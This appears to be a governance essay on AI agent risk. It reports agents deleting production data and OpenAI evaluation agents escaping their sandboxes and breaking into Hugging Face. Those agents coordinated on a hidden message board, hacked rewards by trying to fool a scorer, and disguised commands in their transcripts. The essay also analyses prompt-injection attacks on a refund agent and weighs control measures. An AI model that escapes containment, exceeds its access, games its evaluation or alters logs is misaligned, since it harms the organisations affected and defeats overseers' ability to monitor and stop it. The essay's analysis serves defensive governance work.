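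*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work disappeared. If these second-hand reports are right, narrower access or a separate copy would again have prevented the loss.

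### Amazon's "user error"

The cause of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, is in dispute. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the 13-hour outage in December 2025 began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

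Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the outage.

Both accounts can be true. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to production systems, which would probably have stopped the deletion. So Amazon has a good case that a known control was missing. Its comparison with manual work is less convincing, because it leaves out how likely an engineer would be to delete a working system to fix it. Permissions that were safe with experienced staff can be risky with a tool that behaves differently.

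### How often the controls are missing

IBM's yearly survey of organisations with data breaches gives some idea of how common such gaps are, though its AI figures concern attacks on AI systems more than mistakes by agents. Of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those organisations had no AI access controls (IBM, 2025). Of the AI-related incidents, 60% compromised data and 31% disrupted operations.

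The 97% means little unless we know how many of the other organisations also lacked access controls. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the new edition, makes a comparison possible. About one in five of its 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole sample, 40% used access controls on AI models and data. These figures imply that about 31% of the organisations without the controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them.

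That large difference favours a very ordinary control, but it probably overstates the control's effect. Organisations that control access to AI are likely to be careful in other ways, and Emerging Europe points out that the IBM report does not establish causation. An organisation that has just had an AI breach may also judge its controls more harshly than one that hasn't. Every organisation in the sample had suffered some kind of data breach, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, so the survey leaves out organisations that avoided one.

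IBM, which sells security products, traced many of the AI-related breaches to familiar weaknesses such as vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. But prompt injection was one of the two costliest types of incident, at an average of $5.89 million.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards on its released models to find the limit of what the models could do, and ran each agent in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents.

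The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. It also let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The two reports give this timeline:

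| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, left one another notes on a shared internal service and reached the internet | An internal team saw both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring alert led staff to the run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
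| 7–8 July | Started new message boards and reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | No new major step in either report | Hugging Face announced an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
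| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents; it made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

The alert of 27 June gave staff a clear chance to intervene. They investigated and found that agents in the run were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The rebuild closed the weaknesses that OpenAI knew about, but agents found others within about a day of the restart.

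OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert of 19 July came eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face, and it concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected this activity to Hugging Face when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

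### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they believed would check their work. OpenAI's report still largely gives the more obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and inferred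 from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

This was reward hacking, and faulty tests encouraged it. An agent started the main board after concluding that nobody could solve its task as set, and asked for ideas in its first message. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

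The independent findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI on questions agreed with the company, which could remove non-public information from their report. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions.

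### A failure of ordinary security?

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry for security staff, concludes that the techniques were ordinary but the agents' autonomy was new. Exposed credentials and unknown software flaws are familiar parts of an intrusion, but here agents combined them without supervision. The entry's advice is also familiar: isolating any system that runs an agent's code, applying least privilege, using credentials that soon expire, and watching for automated accounts that behave oddly.

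The diary appeared before the independent report and wrongly assumed that the agents wanted the answer key. Its advice still holds, because a sandbox with no route to the internet would have stopped the agents whatever they wanted from Hugging Face. Its warning to treat OpenAI's disclosure partly as marketing is less convincing now that outsiders have read the transcripts, though they did not check every claim in OpenAI's own report.

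In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, University of Sydney academics Riemer and Peter (2026) blame OpenAI more directly, calling the episode "a gross failure of security governance". They argue that describing an agent as "going rogue" shifts blame from the engineers to the technology. The timeline supports them, since people at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

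Riemer and Peter also argue, less convincingly, that the model was the same after the attack as before and had learned nothing from it. The numbers inside the model did not change, but agents stored discoveries on the message board, where later agents picked them up, so the group became more capable. OpenAI also trained the research model during a period when agents were already using an unauthorised board, and found that the training had rewarded similar behaviour.

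### Agents that worked as a group

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected a much smaller incident and has since argued, in a personal capacity, that this one was far more severe than any earlier public case. Six months earlier, a typical reward hack involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra wrote that the July incident felt, by comparison, more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. The evidence of coordination is firmer than this judgement, which extrapolates a trend and depends on at least one more jump of similar size.

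According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer divided the work into projects and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents adopted conventions such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another's work, but they still had conflicts. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

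When the attack accelerated on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it, although their reasoning showed they recognised it as out of bounds. As in some of Vaid's experiments, the agents dissented far less than a company could expect 500 employees to. Together they also reached milestones that the investigators think even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone, so OpenAI's sandboxes had to withstand more than a single agent's abilities.

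The agents also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent disguised commands so that the record showed different ones. The investigators found only small trials of this, aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. But human reviewers read the same transcripts, and a company that relies on an agent's log to detect misconduct needs to know that the agent can't alter it.

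Known principles cover much of this too. Banks keep audit records where the staff they monitor cannot change them, and security teams can isolate shared services as well as sandboxes. The decision in June is the strongest evidence for the novel-risk view. To the people on call, agents leaving notes for one another did not look like an attack. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents.

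### Separate lessons for security and alignment

OpenAI's report discusses the lessons for security and alignment in separate chapters. The security chapter covers how to contain agents whatever they try to do. It says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever against groups of agents, but that defence in depth matters more because these groups find gaps faster and more thoroughly than human attackers. It also recommends that companies continually use their own agents to attack their defences, because a routine change can open a gap at any time. OpenAI is now putting high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation.

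The alignment chapter discusses why the agents tried to break out. OpenAI searched its training records and found earlier cases in which a model had exceeded its limits and been rewarded for it. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post an exact time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time, and scored well. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. So did serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share.

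A stronger sandbox would leave that tendency in place, and the model would still have it in its next task. OpenAI therefore plans to discourage such behaviour during training and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. But better training would not have closed the gaps in the network, which a human attacker could also have used.

OpenAI also changed how staff should respond to alerts. In June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

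OpenAI also repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, to see whether its models would behave this way for customers. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by more than 99%. OpenAI's products can also use a second model to review risky actions before they run. The second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the incident records that OpenAI tested it on.

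This should reassure a company that buys OpenAI's models, but less than the figure suggests, because one agent can start a message board for all the others. Suppose 5% of agents would attempt a break-in under laboratory settings and 0.05% under product settings. Among 10,000 agents, the expected number of attempts falls from 500 to 5, but the chance of at least one is still above 99%. The product settings might also make other agents less likely to join a break-in, but OpenAI's figure does not distinguish between starting one and joining one.

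### Missing reports and the benefit of hindsight

Publicly known incidents are a poor sample of what goes wrong, because errors that are hard to notice seldom make the news. Nobody has counted the agents that work on live data without trouble. Four reported deletions in fifteen months would be alarming if a few thousand agents had access to live data, and much less so if tens of millions did.

Companies also decide what to publish. AWS never released its internal report on the December outage, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people for its account, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. OpenAI described the events of May and June only after the July break-in became public. In IBM's 2025 survey, 8% of organisations did not know whether anyone had breached their AI systems, so they could not have reported a breach.

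Even the recorded cause of an incident can change. An internal Amazon document about a series of outages first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that reference was removed before the staff meeting on the outages, according to Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times. Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the outages and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. A count of AI incidents would differ depending on which version was used.

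Hindsight makes the fourth question too easy to answer. Once investigators know how a failure happened, they can almost always name a known control that would have stopped it. Beforehand, a company must choose among hundreds of controls against failures that mostly never occur. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised. If the system wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand, a run of 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms, each of which might stop the work.

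A fairer test is whether people had good reason to choose the control in advance. Replit and Amazon do badly on this test, because separate databases and a second reviewer were already common practice. Railway had already decided that deletions needed a delay, but it overlooked an old interface. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen the software flaws its agents discovered, but one of its teams had seen agents passing notes and reaching the internet a month before the June alert. It would have been reasonable to require staff to report such behavior to whoever could stop a run, even without knowing what the agents would do next.

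## How the choice changes a company's controls

A company has to choose its controls before it knows how its agent will fail. For example, a retailer's agent might answer customers' emails, look up their orders, and refund up to £200 without human approval. Anyone can email the retailer, and language models can't reliably distinguish a customer's complaint from a hidden instruction, so prompt injection will sometimes work.

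### A normal month and a bad day

In a normal month, the retailer receives 50 hostile emails, and 20% of them succeed. The ten wrongful refunds, of up to £200 each, cost it at most £2,000. The retailer already limits each customer to £200 in refunds a month, a familiar fraud control that stops people who keep claiming their parcels never came. With losses this small, the limit looks sufficient.

Then someone posts a working trick online, and 5,000 hostile emails arrive in one day, each from a different customer account. If 20% succeed, as before, the agent makes 1,000 wrongful refunds and the retailer loses up to £200,000. None of these refunds breaks the per-customer limit.

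If a daily cap halts the agent once its refunds for the day reach £10,000, the retailer can't lose more than that in a day, however often the trick works. Without the cap, the loss could reach £1 million if the trick worked every time.

The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because twenty copies with a cap of £10,000 each could refund £200,000. When the cap halts the agent, someone has to find the cause before restarting it, or the retailer could lose another £10,000 the next day. The cap also doesn't catch slow fraud. If honest refunds come to £6,000 a day, thieves could take £3,000 a day, or £90,000 over 30 days, without reaching the cap. A lower cap would catch more of this, but it would also halt the agent on busy days, such as after Christmas, and leave honest customers waiting for staff.

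Caps on totals are also an old control. Cash machines have long had daily withdrawal limits, and the manufacturer capped its bank transfers. But a retailer with human clerks had less need to cap the total of small refunds, because clerks would take days to read 5,000 emails and somebody would probably mention the strange messages. Once the retailer recognises that copies of an agent tend to fail together, it has a reason to add the cap.

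### What each view would choose

The three views lead to different controls on the refund agent, although they overlap on every subject.

| Subject | Familiar-risk view | Novel-risk view | Extension view | Where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent sees only the sender's orders and refunds only the card that paid | The model that reads emails cannot issue refunds; separate software does so after fixed checks | The familiar limits, with permission checked again at every refund | Least privilege |
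| Testing | Last year's emails, then a staged launch | Thousands of hostile emails sent to many copies at once, repeated after every model update | Last year's emails plus hostile ones, repeated after every model update | A trial before launch |
| Human approval | A manager approves refunds above £200, as for staff | The same, but software blocks suspicious smaller refunds, because people stop reading requests carefully | The same, plus regular checks on how many planted errors the manager catches | A person decides above £200 |
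| Monitoring | Refund totals and complaints, compared with past months | Every step the agent takes, with an automatic halt | Existing fraud reports, plus the £10,000 cap | Someone watches refund totals |
| Incident response | The existing fraud plan | A separate plan for agents: stop every copy, save the logs, return to an earlier version | The existing plan, with an agent failure added and rehearsed | A quick way to stop the agent |
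| Suppliers | The usual security checks and contract | Evidence from the developer's tests, and a second model on standby | The usual contract, plus notice before the model changes | Checks before buying |
| Ownership | The head of customer service | The head of a specialist AI team | The head of customer service, with specialist advice | One named owner |

These choices are typical, but a retailer that shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could well add the cap, because they list circuit breakers among the familiar methods.

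On access, the views differ mainly in detail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends handling AI security within existing security frameworks. In its example, an imaginary company much like the retailer gives a customer-support agent broad access at startup and adds another firm's scheduling tool without reviewing it properly. An attacker takes over the tool, uses permissions that the agent checked earlier and never rechecked, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission at every refund would make this attack harder. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a cautious retailer might let its agent propose refunds but not pay them.

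Some controls for staff also work for AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include limited permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and supplier checks among these in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government. They expect problems with controls that rely on people working at human speed, fearing dismissal or thinking independently. They also warn that a company may believe it governs every agent in a system when a customer is also using one. For example, a customer's agent could send a retailer hundreds of reworded refund requests overnight.

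The views differ more sharply on testing. Suppose the retailer tries the agent on 1,000 of last year's emails, two of which are hostile. If each hostile email has a 20% chance of winning a wrongful refund, there is a 64% chance that both fail and the agent passes. A test with 100 hostile emails would produce about 20 wrongful refunds and expose the problem. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford, and concludes that people need to supervise agents while they work.

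How well people do this is uncertain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. About 31% reviewed changes step by step, 52% checked the result after the agent had finished, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring, so some evidently did more than one. A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. Staff who approve refunds all day may do better or worse than programmers, but the retailer shouldn't assume they read every request.

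*READY or Not* (2026) suggests a way to decide how much review is enough. A company sets the reliability it needs from the agent and its reviewers combined, then looks for the cheapest review policy that achieves it. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 refund requests wrong, and the retailer will accept 20 mistakes. Staff review the 200 requests on which the agent reports the least confidence, and these include 40 of the mistakes. The policy meets the target if staff catch nine in ten of those, leaving 14 mistakes in total, but not if they are tired and catch only six in ten, leaving 26. The policy would also be a poor defence against prompt injection, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may report high confidence.

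People who hold the novel-risk view want monitoring rules that account for what an agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that governing agents is fundamentally different from governing ordinary software, and proposes checking each step against the whole sequence before it. For example, a check might usually allow a £150 refund but block it if the agent had opened an attachment earlier in the same run.

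Many other AI-specific controls use a second model to check the first. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also ran on language models. One described such a check as "another point of failure". The daily cap avoids this problem because ordinary software can enforce it by adding up refunds. The developers also found that controls tended to make agents less useful, and the cap would do the same on a busy day.

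Few organisations seem to have practised for an AI failure. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Grant Thornton, nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. By rehearsing, the retailer would quickly learn whether anyone on duty at night can halt the agent, where the unanswered emails go, and how to find every refund made since the trick appeared.

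The retailer needs different controls for its supplier's part of the risk. In *Where to look for generative AI risks*, Stackpole describes Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) research, based on interviews with 62 executives, that distinguishes risks built into a supplier's model from those a company creates by how it uses the model. The retailer sets the agent's permissions itself, but it may not know that the model has changed unless its contract requires the supplier to tell it. A second model on standby helps if the first becomes unavailable, but the retailer has to test that one too, because different tricks may work on it.

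Ownership is harder to settle than it looks. Fifteen of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed described limited ownership of some risks, because another team had built the component or because they thought the risk lay outside their job. At the retailer, one team might run the email system, another the payments and a third the agent. Unless one person is responsible for the whole process and can stop it, each team may assume that another has set the cap.

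### Mistaking a new failure for a familiar one

A company that treats a new failure as familiar may get false assurance from its controls. The retailer's monthly fraud report shows losses of about £2,000 and no customer above the limit. The report is accurate, but it doesn't show what would happen if 5,000 people used the same trick on the same day.

The best recent evidence of this error comes from Australia's financial regulator. APRA (2026) examined selected large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025, and observed a tendency to treat AI risk as "just another technology". It found weak monitoring of AI systems after launch and weak control over changes to them. Firms had not yet adapted their access controls to AI agents. They also relied on occasional checks of small samples, which suit a process that stays the same better than a model that changes. Few had tested how they would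 replace a critical AI supplier.

APRA does not say how many firms had each weakness, and it does not report that any weakness led to a loss. Its letter is still more persuasive than a survey because the regulator examined the firms instead of relying only on what executives chose to report. APRA expects firms to apply its existing standards and add what is missing, such as a list of all their AI uses and continuous monitoring. It did not conclude that they needed a separate system for AI.

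Teams that build agents are sometimes more careful than this suggests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and found that teams made agents reliable mainly through system-level design. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Those teams had kept an old control, human oversight, and limited their agents enough for it to work. They would have to reconsider that control if they let agents run for hundreds of steps.

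### Mistaking a familiar failure for a new one

Treating familiar risks as new wastes time and can leave a company without basic controls. In 2024 David Polgar, founder of the non-profit All Tech Is Human, complained that people often view AI through a "mystical newness lens", which can paralyse their response to ordinary problems such as data protection and false advertising. Polgar was one of the experts consulted for MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*.

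van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, describe how this happened at a global financial firm they call FinCo. They interviewed 17 of its leaders in 2025. Executives had become alarmed when staff began using unapproved AI tools, and the board asked for a comprehensive AI policy. The policy took nearly a year, involved hundreds of people, and was out of date when they finished it. New committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals once a month and high-risk ones once a quarter. Risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria as well. An agent prototype that carried little risk and used no sensitive data took six months to get through.

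FinCo had also built a safe internal chatbot that blocked outgoing internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal details. These basic controls worked for any use of the chatbot. But employees needed approval from both the legal team and a committee before they could use it. The extra reviews frustrated teams, who went back to unapproved tools outside the firm's protections. Those tools then spread more widely than before.

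FinCo is one firm, and its slow reviews may have stopped some bad projects that the researchers did not hear about. But such a queue can build up anywhere. Suppose a committee can review 10 proposals a month and receives 40. The queue grows by 30 a month, so after six months 180 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait a year and a half. If three quarters of the proposals are routine and can go ahead under standard rules, only 10 a month need the committee, and it can keep up.

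Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy BCG suggest a similar split in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*. They think at least 75% of proposals could go ahead without waiting for approval, though they offer this as a possibility and not a measured result. Van der Meulen and colleagues found such a split in use at another heavily regulated organisation. Teams there could proceed on their own with approved tools if the risk was low, and only high-risk projects went to full committee review. The organisation later checked whether the projects' risk had changed.

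None of this evidence shows which error is more common. A company can also make both at once. For example, a committee might spend six months on the refund agent's ethics while nobody checks whether the cap covers every copy of the agent.

### Five questions for sorting a risk

A company can avoid much of this by asking the same few questions about each use of AI:

1. **Is the harm known?** If it is, the company can use its loss records and existing limits. If not, it needs expert review before any use.
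2. **Is the cause understood?** If not, the company should test for that cause directly and start small.
3. **Does the assumption behind each existing control still hold?** The company keeps the controls for which it does, and adapts or replaces the others.
4. **Can failures spread together?** If they can, the company should limit the total loss as well as each individual one.
5. **Can someone undo the action?** If not, the company should add a delay or require approval first.

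The last question matters even when the stakes are low. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user in Australia. It removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the change.

The table applies the questions to the refund agent, to an assistant that drafts letters and reports for the retailer's staff to edit and send, and to a company that develops frontier models.

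| Question | Refund agent | Drafting assistant | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm known? | Yes: wrongful refunds | Yes: false or confidential statements | Partly: loss of control has only a short record |
| Cause understood? | Partly: nobody can predict which wording will work | Mostly: models invent facts, and staff can look for this | Partly: training can produce behaviour that nobody intended |
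| Assumption holds? | No: a limit per customer assumes few fraudsters at a time | Yes, while staff read each draft | Often not: a sandbox built for one agent may not hold hundreds |
| Failures spread? | Yes: one trick can fool every copy | Somewhat: drafts can repeat a mistake, but several people read them | Yes: to every customer that uses the model |
| Action undone? | Rarely, once the money has gone | Yes, until someone sends the draft | Sometimes: a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not one that people have downloaded |

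The retailer can therefore keep its fraud team, loss records and per-customer limit for the refund agent. It should add the cap, test the agent with hostile emails and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. It could also hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff have time to cancel a suspicious batch, though honest customers would then wait a day longer for their money.

The drafting assistant needs far fewer controls. The retailer can provide an approved tool, tell staff what they may not paste into it, and make whoever sends a letter responsible for its contents. Mills and colleagues list a similar assistant, which summarises meetings and drafts follow-up emails, among the uses that need no individual review. They think most companies should prohibit an agent that can start transactions without human approval, runs on a newly adopted model, and draws on outside data. The refund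 agent nearly fits that description, and some retailers would reasonably refuse to use it even with a cap.

The two systems also pose risks to different parties. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) recommends governing automated work separately from work that AI assists. Automation mostly endangers the organisation, through legal claims or failed operations, whereas an assistant mostly affects the worker, who may lose skills or stop exercising judgement. A fraud report won't detect this loss of skill or judgement, so managers might occasionally ask staff to write a letter unaided. If the retailer lets the assistant send its own drafts, it should go through the questions again, because nobody will be reading the letters before they go out.

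### Different answers for frontier developers

The refund problem is larger for a model's developer. Suppose 2,000 retailers run refund agents on the same model, each with a daily cap of £10,000. A trick that works on all the agents could cost the retailers £20 million a day without any of them exceeding its cap. The developer may notice the same text reaching many customers at once, if its privacy terms allow it to check.

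The developer can also release an update to 1% of customers first. If the update makes agents easier to fool, only 20 retailers are exposed, and their caps limit their combined losses to £200,000 a day. Releasing in stages doesn't help when someone discovers a trick months after the full release. The developer then needs a way to return every customer to an earlier version, which works only if that version resists the trick.

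Developers also have to ask the five questions well before they prepare a model for customers, because they use their newest models themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. It adds that this year's first real loss-of-control incidents, which were limited in extent, all began with developers' internal agents. Developers therefore need limits on what all their internal agents can do together, and named staff who can stop them.

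Yet developers' published plans are weak on this kind of ordinary governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the plans of 12 developers a median score of 20% for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and none had a central team to coordinate its AI risk management. The scores are a year old, and some developers may do more than they publish. A retailer can ask its supplier who has the authority to stop a release and when that person last did so.
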